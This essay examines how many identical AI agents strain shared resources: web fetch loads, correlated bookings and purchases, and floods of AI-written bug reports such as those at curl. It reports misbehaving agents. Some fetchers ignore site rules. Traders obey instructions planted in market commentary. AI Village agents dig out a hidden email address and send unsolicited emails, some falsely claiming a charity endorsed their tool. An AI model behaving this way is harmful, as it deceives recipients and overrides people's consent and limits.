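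Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt, but their test could not show a violation because their own robots.txt allowed everything. They observed that OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and a fetcher that doesn't read the rules can follow them only by chance or if it learns them some other way. The evidence for xAI is weaker because the researchers couldn't add their tag to the file's address, and nothing else distinguishes xAI's fetcher from a browser. Anthropic's fetcher read the file before fetching its first page and again after 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule can take about an hour to reach it.

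Ignoring a site's request to wait does more harm after a 503, the code for a temporarily unavailable server, than after a 429, the code for too many requests, because an overloaded server often sends a 503. OpenAI's fetcher retried after a 503 before the requested ten seconds had passed. After a 429, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers both gave up, which puts less load on a site than waiting and retrying would. In the paper's main results, OpenAI's fetcher sent three to eight requests after a general server error, but the paper's fuller list gives three or four.

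### When copies share a page

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse fetched pages across customers, so a site would often avoid a heavy load even if ten thousand customers asked about it on the same day. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking a second question from a different account, about a code that the first answer had not contained. The second answer was correct and the site had received no new request, so the service must have kept the page itself rather than only the first answer.

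Suppose ten thousand people ask an assistant in one day when a small museum opens, and the answer is on a single page. If OpenAI's service fetches that page again every 30 minutes, the museum receives about 48 requests. Anthropic and xAI would fetch it once or a few times, and some customers would get yesterday's opening hours. The DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI apps fetched the test page again for every question, so they would send at least ten thousand requests. The total depends on whether and for how long each company stores the page, which the museum can't see.

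As with a site's own cache, sharing works only if the copies ask for the same address. All three services treated a page as new when the researchers added an item to the end of its address, as many sites do for a search term or a date. Ten thousand copies that each look for a different date in a booking calendar would therefore cause ten thousand requests to the site, even through the services that share. Chen and colleagues left several minutes between the questions in their sharing tests, so it is unknown whether the services would hold back duplicate requests until the first page arrived if a thousand questions came in the same second.

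Fetchers might also treat new pages on unknown sites differently from established ones. Their behavior can change during a study, too. Anthropic's fetcher at first ignored requests not to store a page, but began following them on the test sites in mid-October, in the middle of the study.

### Why other counts are higher

Chen and colleagues gave the service one address and counted requests for that page, finding a median of one per question. *Are LLM Web Search Engines Sustainable?* (2026), in which Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti audited ChatGPT and Claude, found 10 to 40 fetches per question. Both results can be right because the audit, as Chen and colleagues summarize it, counted all the fetches that one question set off. A service that has to find its own sources will usually open pages on several sites, and forty fetches spread across forty sites would add only one request to each.

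Other studies of whole questions report figures in between. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) analyzed about 14,000 conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare models. It found that Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question, while 34% of Google Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's involved no explicit fetch. The average over all questions is therefore lower than the counts for questions that need a search.

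Load estimates also depend on what counts as a fetch. RESONEO (2026), a French search-marketing consultancy, captured more than 1,200 ChatGPT answers in July 2026. ChatGPT retrieved 58,000 addresses for them, nearly 50 per answer, but opened only 760 of the pages. For the rest it used a title and about 200 characters of text supplied by a search engine, which puts no load on the site at that moment. RESONEO sells advice on visibility in such answers, and it could see only ChatGPT's side, so it may have missed some fetches. Even so, the number of addresses retrieved can clearly be many times the number of pages requested.

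Some questions concentrate their requests on a few sites. Search Engine Land reports that when a user asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, it first drew up a list of candidates and then ran a separate search for each, to find specifications, reviews and prices. If one shop or review site covers most of the products, a single question can bring it a dozen page requests. The number that matters to a site is

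*requests = questions that lead there × pages opened there × requests per page × share not answered from a stored copy*.

Chen and colleagues measured the third factor and part of the fourth. The audit's figure of 10 to 40 is closer to the second factor summed over every site a question touches. To estimate the load on one site, its owner would also need the first factor, which only the AI companies know.

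### How much of the harm comes from copies that behave well

AI traffic to these sites comes mainly from companies collecting pages in bulk, mostly for training, and from agents fetching a page to answer one person. Either kind of client can misbehave by hiding its identity, downloading the same files repeatedly or retrying without pause.

Triplegangers went down because a crawler that identified itself was collecting its pages in bulk. The extra bandwidth at Commons was also largely due to bulk collection. The $5,000 bill at Read the Docs came from a bug, and SourceHut's outages involved bulk collection by disguised crawlers. The evidence in these cases doesn't point to many well-behaved agents each fetching a page for somebody. The Wikidata outage is a possible exception. Agents were active, but Wikimedia isn't sure they caused the outage, and some of them were misbehaving in other ways.

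So at most one of the documented outages can be attributed to well-behaved copies, and that case is uncertain. Their share of the load is larger. User-triggered fetches made up 3.66% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cloudflare, and about a fifth of AI bot traffic in mid-2025, according to a Fastly figure cited by Chen and colleagues. If those proportions held for all of Wikimedia's bots, user-triggered fetches would cause between 2% and 13% of its most expensive traffic. This estimate is loose because many of Wikimedia's bots have nothing to do with AI, which would lower it, and both companies' counts miss fetchers that pose as browsers, as xAI's does, which would raise it.

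The share may not stay this small. Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare's finding that fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025. A crawler's owner can slow it down and has some choice about when it collects a page, but a person who has asked a question is waiting for the answer. User-triggered fetches will therefore bunch together whenever many people want to know the same thing.

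Site owners can't easily watch for this change, because ten thousand copies that each open one page can leave the same kind of log as one crawler using ten thousand addresses. The best clue is which pages the visitors request. A crowd of users would be unlikely to request every old commit in every project, so SourceHut's visitors were almost certainly crawlers. A rush on this week's appointments at a clinic would look much more like agents acting for patients.

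Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that large companies don't always know how much traffic they send, and that several teams in one company may be collecting the same data.

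## Identical agents that buy or book the same thing at once

Copies of an agent that buy or book things compete for a limited stock, both with one another and with people who search for themselves. For example, a restaurant can give its corner table at seven o'clock to only one party. How many copies and people end up with nothing depends largely on how many pick the same item.

### Why copies choose alike

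Copies of an agent have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model continues a text. The operator also puts the same instructions before every customer's request. If two customers ask for roughly the same thing, their copies start with nearly the same text and tend to continue it in the same way.

The copies then read the same results. A search for Italian restaurants near the station returns one ranking, and every copy that runs the search within a few minutes finds the same name at the top. Copies can also act at the same time because many customers send their requests when tickets go on sale or a clinic releases next week's appointments, and scheduled agents often start on the hour.

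Customers differ in budget, diet and address, and copies that receive these details may choose differently. Their choices are therefore most alike when customers leave most of the decision to the model, as in a restaurant request for "somewhere nice for two at seven".

### Why identical copies can't spread out by themselves

Deterministic copies always take the same action given the same state and input. If they all start in the same state, they all take the same first action. If the world then responds to all of them in the same way, they stay in the same state as each other and take the same second action, and so on. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that, for this reason, identical processors connected in a ring have no deterministic way to elect a leader.

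Better reasoning doesn't help, because every copy reasons the same way. A copy might predict that the others will all choose the top-ranked restaurant and pick the second instead, but the others will do the same.

Copies can make different choices if each one draws its own random number, if they have distinct identities and a rule that uses them, or if an outside party assigns the choices. Sharing a rule does no harm if the rule is random and the draws are independent. Mori and Johnson (2026) make this point about language models in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* and attribute the problem to similar deterministic reasoning about a shared history, which correlates the agents' actions.

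The target's response can also put the copies in different states. When a restaurant accepts twenty bookings and refuses the rest, the accepted copies are in a different state from the refused ones, but the refused copies are all still in the same state.

### A thousand copies and fifty restaurants

Suppose 1,000 copies each look for a table at 7 p.m. in a town with 50 restaurants. Each restaurant has 20 tables, so there is one table for every copy. All the copies see the same ranking of the restaurants.

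If all 1,000 copies first request the top-ranked restaurant, 20 get a table and the other 980 all try the next one. Another 20 succeed there, and 960 move on. Everybody has a table after 50 rounds, but the copies have sent 25,500 requests, of which 24,500 failed. If each copy gives up after three refusals, only 60 customers get a table, and 47 restaurants stay empty. People who use the same ranking suffer too, because the copies have just filled the restaurants they try first.

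If each copy picks a restaurant at random, about 910 get a table at the first attempt. The number of copies that arrive at a given restaurant varies around 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so some restaurants turn copies away while others have tables left over. On average 1.76 tables per restaurant stay free, or 88 in the whole town, so 88 copies have to try again.

If somebody assigns each copy to a restaurant, all 1,000 get a table with one request each. Serial numbers could achieve the same result without any messages: copies 1 to 20 would take the first restaurant, copies 21 to 40 the second, and so on. But the numbers would have to run without gaps and cover only the copies that want a table that evening, and only the operator could assign them that way. Choosing a restaurant by the last digits of a customer number would work about as well as choosing at random.

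A little randomness helps much less than full randomness. If 600 copies still choose the top-ranked restaurant and the other 400 spread evenly over the remaining 49, about 420 get a table at the first attempt. Language models usually have some randomness because they draw each word from a set of probabilities. This helps only to the extent that it changes which restaurant they choose, not just how they word the answer.

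### How alike shopping agents' choices are

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and let models from three companies buy from it. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The model received a screenshot and an instruction to choose a good product for a typical person.

If a model had no preference among the eight products, it would choose each one 12.5% of the time. With the products in random positions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands got no purchases. So the models' choices vary between attempts, but far less than random choices would.

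The researchers measured the effect of position by generating 500 versions of the page for each kind of product, with random positions, prices, ratings and badges, and fitting a statistical model to the AI models' choices. All three AI models favored the top row. GPT-4.1 also strongly favored the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

By these estimates, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product about 37% of the time if all eight products were identical. Suppose that 1,000 copies each want one product and the shop has 125 of every kind, enough for everybody. About 370 copies would try to buy the top-left product, and only about 730 of the 1,000 would succeed at the first attempt. If the copies chose evenly at random, about 970 would succeed. Allouah and colleagues did not measure shortages, because they studied single choices from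 a shop that never ran out.

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Position still mattered when the models received a plain ranked list instead of a picture, so a shop can't remove the effect by offering agents a data feed. A badge can shift a fleet's choices even further. When a product that a model would choose 10% of the time was labeled "Overall Pick", the model chose it between 20% and 43% of the time, depending on the model.

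When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted among the products, and the model's preference changed from the bottom row to the top row. People's habits change slowly and one person at a time, but an operator that updates its model changes the habits of every copy on the same day. A seller would see a sudden rush or drop in purchases without having changed anything.

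The models in this study are from 2025, so their particular preferences are probably out of date. Another 2025 study, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues), run at Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchanged messages with businesses' agents, and paid. The customers' agents took a different shortcut, accepting the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. Most models almost never accepted third offers, although GPT-4.1 accepted 13% of them in the contractor market.

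The stronger models in this simulation showed hardly any preference for a position in the search results, which seems to contradict Allouah and colleagues. But Bansal and colleagues tested position with three identical businesses in a text list, and an agent still had to exchange messages with them before it paid. Whether a model favors a position or the first offer apparently depends on the setting, and either habit can lead copies to the same seller. If copies favor the first offer, the business with the fastest automatic reply could become the first choice of every copy that writes to it.

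When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, most models still contacted only a small fraction of them, and the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Why a larger fleet does not average out

In a large crowd, individual quirks tend to cancel out. One person's preference for a distant clinic offsets another's for a nearby one, so clinics can predict their share of patients fairly well. Much of this benefit is lost when copies of one agent make the choices, and a standard formula gives the size of the loss.

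Write each copy's action as a number, for example 1 if it books at clinic A and 0 if it books at clinic B. Let σ² be the variance of one copy's action from day to day, and let ρ be the correlation between any two copies' actions, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always change together. The variance of the mean action of *N* copies is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, divided by *N*²:

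Var(mean) = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

As the fleet grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* shrinks toward zero, but ρσ² stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 copies each book one appointment a day, each copy is equally likely to choose clinic A or clinic B, and each clinic has 550 appointments a day. If the copies choose independently, the number choosing clinic A has a standard deviation of 16, and one of the clinics runs out on fewer than one day in 500. If the correlation ρ between any two copies' choices is only 0.1, the standard deviation is 159, and one of the clinics runs out on roughly three days in four. With a million copies and 550,000 appointments per clinic, independent copies would almost never fill either clinic, but copies with a correlation of 0.1 would still do so on roughly three days in four.

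The formula covers only variation from one occasion to another. If every copy chooses clinic A every day, the variance is zero, but A still runs out every morning. A fleet can therefore do harm because its copies share a fixed preference, because they shift their choices together, or both. A low measured correlation rules out only the shared shifts.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for failures that arise when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, apply the idea to finance. They show mathematically that when a fleet of agents shares one model, extreme losses cannot fall below a certain minimum, however large the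 fleet grows. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this minimum and that regulators would have to limit dependence on any single model in advance. Their parameters are illustrative, so the paper supports the form of the argument but does not estimate the size of the losses.

### Correlated traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations, which varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each situation five times per model and averaged the results. Then they subtracted the part of each model's trades that a straight-line response to the price gap could explain, and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

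The remainders were more alike when the two models were more capable. The researchers measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by ratings based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The pair's average capability and whether one company had made both models together explained 58% of the variation in correlation when the researchers used the test scores, and 48% when they used the ratings. Having the same maker had no significant effect. The shared part had a variance of 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5. Mixing any number of such models could therefore cut the variance by about half at most.

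Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the result is less certain than its reported significance suggests. Averaging five runs also raises the measured correlation, because it removes some of the randomness of a single trade. A sensible trader may well respond to recent price movements or analysts' views, so some of the similarity between models may reflect good judgment. Ross and colleagues compared different models and did not measure how alike copies of one model are. Copies should be at least as alike as different models, because they share their training as well as everything that different models share.

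They then simulated a market in a single asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each run, copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model) traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The price rose when traders bought more than they sold and fell when they sold more.

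When the language models had good information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the traders grew. When only language models traded, the average error was about 1.3 with the Gemini model, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. This order matched how strongly each model traded on a given price gap.

In another version, every trader also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, the models still beat the noise traders. When all eight pieces claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower one, the error grew with the models' share of the market. When only language models traded, the error was five to seven times as large as when only noise traders did. The share of the models' orders that pushed the price toward the true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and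 42% for Sonnet.

The commentary contained an instruction, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models obey text they read. It also varied the models' share of the market but not the number of traders, so it did not test whether the shared error persists as a fleet grows. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst in both versions. This fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to separate capability from their other differences. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated market with one asset leaves out much of a real one.

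The simulated market produced a good result because every purchase raised the price and so reduced the reason for the next purchase. Each trader could see the combined effect of all the others in the price. A booking page has no such signal, so a restaurant with 20 tables looks equally attractive to the first copy and the twentieth, after which it is full. Agreement among copies helps when one answer is right for all of them, as with the value of an asset, but does harm when the best choice for each copy depends on what the others choose.

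### Other seeds and other models

An operator might hope to make copies differ by giving them different random seeds (the starting numbers for their random draws) or by using several models. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried both in teams of agents that wrote and reviewed code, rated résumés, or reviewed scientific papers. The agents in each team had different roles, such as checking code for security or for readability. After each of five rounds, they saw either a summary or the text of one another's judgments.

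In most settings, the variance among the agents' scores fell to half or less over the rounds, and the later rounds changed the average score far less than the early ones. For code, the teams reduced security flaws overall by up to 50%, but some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round in code that the reviewers had rated ready to use. In the résumé task, the researchers gave one agent a biased instruction for two rounds. The bias spread to the other agents and remained after the instruction was gone.

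Ten runs with different seeds produced different scores and differently written code, but the same failures. The researchers also tried mixed teams, with six arrangements of three models for code, six for reviewing papers and four for résumés. These did no better, and the problem remained in each task. Models from different companies shared several blind spots in the code, such as a flaw that lets an attacker redirect a site's visitors to another address.

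These agents read one another's output, unlike the copies that book tables, so much of the convergence probably came from that exchange. The findings about shared flaws apply more directly to separate copies. If models from different companies miss the same flaw, adding a second model protects less than it seems to. Even so, Allouah and colleagues found that different models preferred different watches and different positions on the page. A mixture of models would therefore spread shoppers out somewhat, but how much probably has to be measured for each kind of choice.

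### Agents in congestion games

The El Farol Bar problem is the standard model of a choice that is good only if few others make it. Each evening, *N* people decide separately whether to go to a bar, which is pleasant if at most *C* of them come and unpleasant otherwise. Any prediction of attendance that everyone believes and acts on will therefore be wrong.

Mori and Johnson ran 43 such games with three or four language-model agents over 30 to 100 rounds. Each agent knew *N* and *C* and saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds, but could not communicate with the others. An agent gained a point if it went when there was room or stayed away when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. For comparison, the researchers calculated how often the bar would be overcrowded if each agent went at random with probability *C*/*N*.

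In games with three agents and room for one, they gave all three the same short description of a personality:

| Behavior of all three agents | Rounds with too many agents |
|---|---|
| Cautious, avoids crowds | 25% |
| Goes at random one time in three (calculated) | 25.9% |
| Tosses a coin (calculated) | 50% |
| Contrarian, does the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Expects recent patterns to continue | 81% |
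| Optimistic about finding room | 89% |

The contrarian agents failed much as expected from the symmetry argument, since three agents that all try to do the opposite of the majority tend to do the same thing. The cautious agents matched the random rule, but only by staying away most of the time. Across all the games, many of them went dozens of rounds without getting a place.

The optimists are a clear case of a fixed shared preference. Mori and Johnson measured diversity from the correlations between agents' actions, and the three optimists scored 2.98 out of a possible 3, as if they acted almost independently. But all three went to the bar about nine times in ten, and only their rare evenings at home were uncorrelated.

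In games where four agents each chose whether to go to a bar with room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overcrowded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random would have overcrowded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson infer that more capable agents can do worse together, but they note that the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in the agents' personalities and in how randomness was added.

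Their figures are also hard to reconcile. With four agents and room for two, at least three agents must have gone in every overcrowded round. If 72.5% of rounds were overcrowded, the average agent went to a crowded bar in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper places 19 of the 20 agents from its large-model games with four players in a group of 42 whose average was 20.6%. Even if the other 23 agents in the group had never gone to a crowded bar, the 19 could have averaged at most 46%. Unless the figures come from different runs, one of them is wrong, and the comparison between large and small models needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

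In a follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used agents that knew neither the capacity nor the number of other agents, which is closer to the position of a copy booking a table. When the resource was scarce, mixing models and learning from past rewards each made overload worse, while the risk of overload fell when agents formed groups. The harm from mixing models is another reason not to rely on adding a second model to prevent overload.

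Agents that could talk did somewhat better in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025). Twenty of them formed social groups, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity. Agents can also stay away together, as in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), where groups left capacity unused even though their members had evidence that it had increased.

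A three-player game is very different from a thousand copies of an agent using a booking site. The players also knew they were in a game and got feedback after every round, whereas a copy usually books once and never learns how many others tried. Copies on a booking site have less information, so they are unlikely to coordinate better than the players did by reasoning alone.

### Evidence from real bookings

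Together, these experiments are good evidence that copies of an agent make similar choices, and simple arithmetic shows what follows if stock is short. But none of them involved a real purchase or reservation, and they don't show whether any particular restaurant, clinic or shop has been harmed or how often this happens. Agents that buy things are fairly new. OpenAI announced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025.

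Signs that identical agents are booking at once would include a top-ranked restaurant that fills within minutes while similar ones further down the list stay empty, together with a burst of failed requests that moves down the ranking in order. This pattern would be better evidence than a full restaurant alone, because popular places fill up anyway. A booking platform could look for it in its own logs, though it would still need to know which requests came from agents.

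Ticket scalping can cause a similar burst of purchases, but it is a different problem. A scalper uses many bots to buy far more tickets than one person can use, in order to resell them at a profit. The bots often have to evade a limit on tickets per customer, so the limit hinders them if the seller can enforce it. Ten thousand copies of an agent that each buy one ticket for a different person who wants to see the concert don't break the limit. A count of all automated purchases would include both kinds, so it can't show how much of a sell-out is due to ordinary customers' agents.

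## Messages, bug reports and applications sent by many copies

Copies of an agent can also use up people's time. A volunteer, an editor or a charity worker can read and judge only so many messages in a week, and thousands of copies writing to them can use up that capacity. A website can answer repeated requests from a cache, but a person has to read each message and can save effort only by recognizing that it repeats an earlier one. A volunteer project also can't add readers as quickly as a website can rent servers.

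### What a message costs each side

The effort of writing messages used to limit how many were sent. Anyone who reported a flaw in a program had to find it, check it and describe it, which could take a day. An agent does this with almost no effort from its user, but the project's maintainers take as long as before to judge the report.

Suppose 5,000 copies of an agent each send one report to an open-source project. Three volunteers run the project, and each has five hours a week to spare. If each report takes one volunteer 15 minutes to assess, assessing them all takes 1,250 hours, or about 83 weeks at that pace.

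Fifteen minutes is a low estimate. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation gives a figure of two to eight hours per report. At two hours each, the same reports would take 10,000 hours.

Even accurate reports can take up much of the volunteers' time if most are duplicates. Suppose the code contains 20 flaws that the agent can find, and each of the 5,000 reports correctly describes one of them. At most 20 reports contain anything new, and assessing those takes five hours. If the volunteers can recognize a duplicate in two minutes, the other 4,980 still take 166 hours. Copies that share a model and read the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, just as copies shopping from one page choose the same product.

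A simple condition describes when a report is worth sending. Let *c* be the sender's cost of producing it, *b* the sender's benefit if the project accepts it, and *p* the chance of that. On average the sender gains if

*p* × *b* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose a project pays $500 for a report of a real flaw. If a report takes a day that the sender values at $200, sending it is profitable only if it has more than a 40% chance of being right. If an agent produces the report for $1, the chance only has to be above 0.2%. At 0.2%, the project reads an average of 500 reports for each one that is right, which takes 125 hours at 15 minutes each. This reading time doesn't affect whether sending is profitable, because the sender doesn't bear it.

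### curl ends its rewards

curl is a program and code library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and online services. Daniel Stenberg founded it almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. Slides by Stenberg (2026) list seven people on its security team. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, a program that pays people who find security flaws.

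Axios quotes Stenberg's estimate that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. One week in January 2026 began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, one of his weekly emails to subscribers, wrote that some of the seven described real bugs and took a good while to handle, but none was a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could exploit. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that the bug-bounty payments would stop on 31 January to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

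In March the project reopened its page on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, without offering rewards. The worthless reports had largely stopped, but the project was receiving more reports than ever. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, slightly above the level in 2024, before the AI-written reports began.

The condition above predicts part of this, since taking away the $500 removes the reason to send a report that will almost certainly fail, but it can't explain why good reports multiplied. Better models probably did more than the change at curl, because people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that in February, when the worthless reports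 were still recent, Stenberg had already told an open-source conference that AI tools sometimes find flaws that other tools miss.

### Good reports that still overwhelm

By late May 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, which Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, described as four to five times the rate of 2024 and double that of 2025. Combining these rates with the confirmed shares gives a rough picture, in which 100 stands for the number of reports in 2024:

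| | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | about 15 | about 85 |
| 2025 | 200–250 | under 13 | 190 or more |
| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 60–80 | 336–425 |

Although the quality recovered, the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities rose by about three quarters from 2025 to 2026. Many of these described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, so they were worth reading, but reading them took time. Confirmed vulnerabilities, which take the most work, rose at least sixfold. For each one, the team has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the bug entered the code, and publish an advisory for users. If dismissing a report takes two hours and dealing with a real vulnerability takes eight, the two ends of Robinson's range, the average report took 2.3 hours in 2025 and 2.9 in 2026. With twice as many reports,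 the total work grew about two and a half times.

Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on the reports and that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his hours. He also wrote that the backlog grows unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive, as happens with a web server's queue. Halfway through that release cycle, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for publication, a record for the project.

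Even if every report sent to curl were accurate and courteous, the harm would remain, because a project has more to repair when all its reports are true than when most are false. Still, each repaired flaw makes software safer on billions of devices, and attackers can use the same tools to find flaws that nobody reports. It is reasonable to think the world gained from the reports, even though the work fell on seven people.

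The benefit of finding these flaws depends on how serious they are. In May, Stenberg said that every vulnerability of the last few years had been of low or medium severity. Many newer reports concern strange combinations of curl's options that no real application is likely to use. The project can't ignore the minor vulnerabilities, because each real one is entitled to a number in the public CVE catalog, and if curl refuses to assign it, someone else can do so on appeal. But in September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw, found with the company's scanning tool, that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours, rated it high severity, and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

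The curl evidence doesn't establish that copies of an agent sent the reports. Stenberg believes that almost every report now involves AI to some degree, but reporters rarely mention the tool, and he can't tell whether a person directed it or an agent found the flaw and filed the report alone. He does see very detailed duplicates that he thinks people could not have written unaided, as one would expect if similar models were reading the same code. Axios links part of the wider flood of reports to OpenClaw, an agent that anybody can set up to search projects for flaws and submit reports unattended. Robinson estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at one time. Many of the senders can't answer questions about what they sent. Because there are so many independent senders, no single operator could have stopped the flood by changing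 one setting.

Reading a report may also take longer than it used to. Stenberg complains of enormous texts that explain everything three times. In a comment under his May post, somebody who had worked on the Linux kernel's rules for AI-found bugs added that such reports open with frightening consequences, which makes them hard to put aside until later. (All this comes on top of the more than 4,000 crawler requests a second that reach curl's website, a figure Eynard (2026) takes from Stenberg's conference talk.)

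### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

AI Village is a long-running public experiment by the nonprofit Sage in which agents built on several companies' models pursue a shared goal, each with its own computer and email account. On 22 December 2025, ten agents received the goal of doing random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, reports that they sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators within a few days. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day. A model wrote the day-by-day part of this account, and the page includes a warning that it may be inaccurate.

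On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed three programmers within half an hour: Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft, then Guido van Rossum, who created Python, and then Rob Pike, who co-created Go. Willison (2025) reconstructed the email to Pike from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes, which shows a programmer's email address even when their profile hides it. Pike responded furiously in public, van Rossum replied "Stop", and the developer Dan Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'".

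Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, then had the agents told to stop sending unsolicited email. He thought they had probably wasted minimal time, and a rough calculation supports this. If each of 300 emails takes a minute to read, together they take five hours, spread across about 300 people.

The emails to Pike and the others were courteous, and the one Willison reproduces was about real achievements. Making them more accurate would not have helped. Pike received one message, so his anger can't have been about the number either. Willison objects that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and this would apply even to a single email. In that respect, the case differs from harms that appear only when many messages add up.

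Copies of an agent could overload one person if each independently chose to email them. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 emailed Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript, on Christmas Eve. A day later, Claude Opus 4.5 listed both men as candidates for its next email. These agents shared a group chat, and their instructions told them to avoid clustering on the same attempt. Agents run by separate operators would have neither safeguard. If 2,000 operators gave their agents the same holiday goal and each agent thanked Torvalds once, he would need about 33 hours to read the emails at one minute each.

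### Emails to charities and journalists

Earlier that autumn, four Claude models in the same project tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to people outside software, according to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* Some emails promoted a web tool to charities that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and others went to game journalists about a puzzle. Most contained false claims. After one charity, Heifer International, politely declined to use the tool, the agents told other organizations that Heifer had validated it and was deploying it worldwide.

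Better agents would not have sent these falsehoods, but they might have reached many more people. The agents invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages arrived. With correct addresses, perhaps ten times as many would have arrived.

Heifer was also the only charity to reply. Two of the agents had each written to it, and a different staff member answered each one. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* reports multiple cases of agents writing on their own to AI researchers.

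### How recipients respond, and who loses access

The most direct defense is to stop accepting messages. The curl project took no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers returned to neglected features and took time off. Only one report reached his private address, and he ignored it. Paying customers kept their support throughout. Several other projects also took a break.

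A month's closure gives people rest but doesn't reduce the number of flaws that agents can find. Stenberg expected a backlog and more duplicates than usual after reopening. Twenty-two vulnerabilities were waiting for the release planned for 14 October, and that month he described all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. A closure in September instead of July would have delayed the report of the high-severity flaw.

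From 26 October, curl therefore required people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, where others can help to assess them. Over 90% of its reports in the last few years had been below high severity. The change puts users at greater risk, because attackers can read about a flaw before anyone receives the fix. Stenberg acknowledges this and sees no way around it.

Other defenses restrict who may submit reports. Some projects ban people who submit bad AI-written reports, according to Axios. A ban on everything that AI helped to find would have excluded the flaw that Anthropic's scanner found. Accepting reports only from people with a record of good ones would shut out even more. Most of curl's reports come from first-time submitters, often under pseudonyms. Such a rule would turn away beginners with correct findings as well as agents.

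A project can also ask senders to do more of the work. In his guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for a short introduction written by a person, a script that reproduces the problem, and a proposed fix. Agents can easily produce the script and the fix, so these requirements probably deter few of them, but they still leave the reader with less work.

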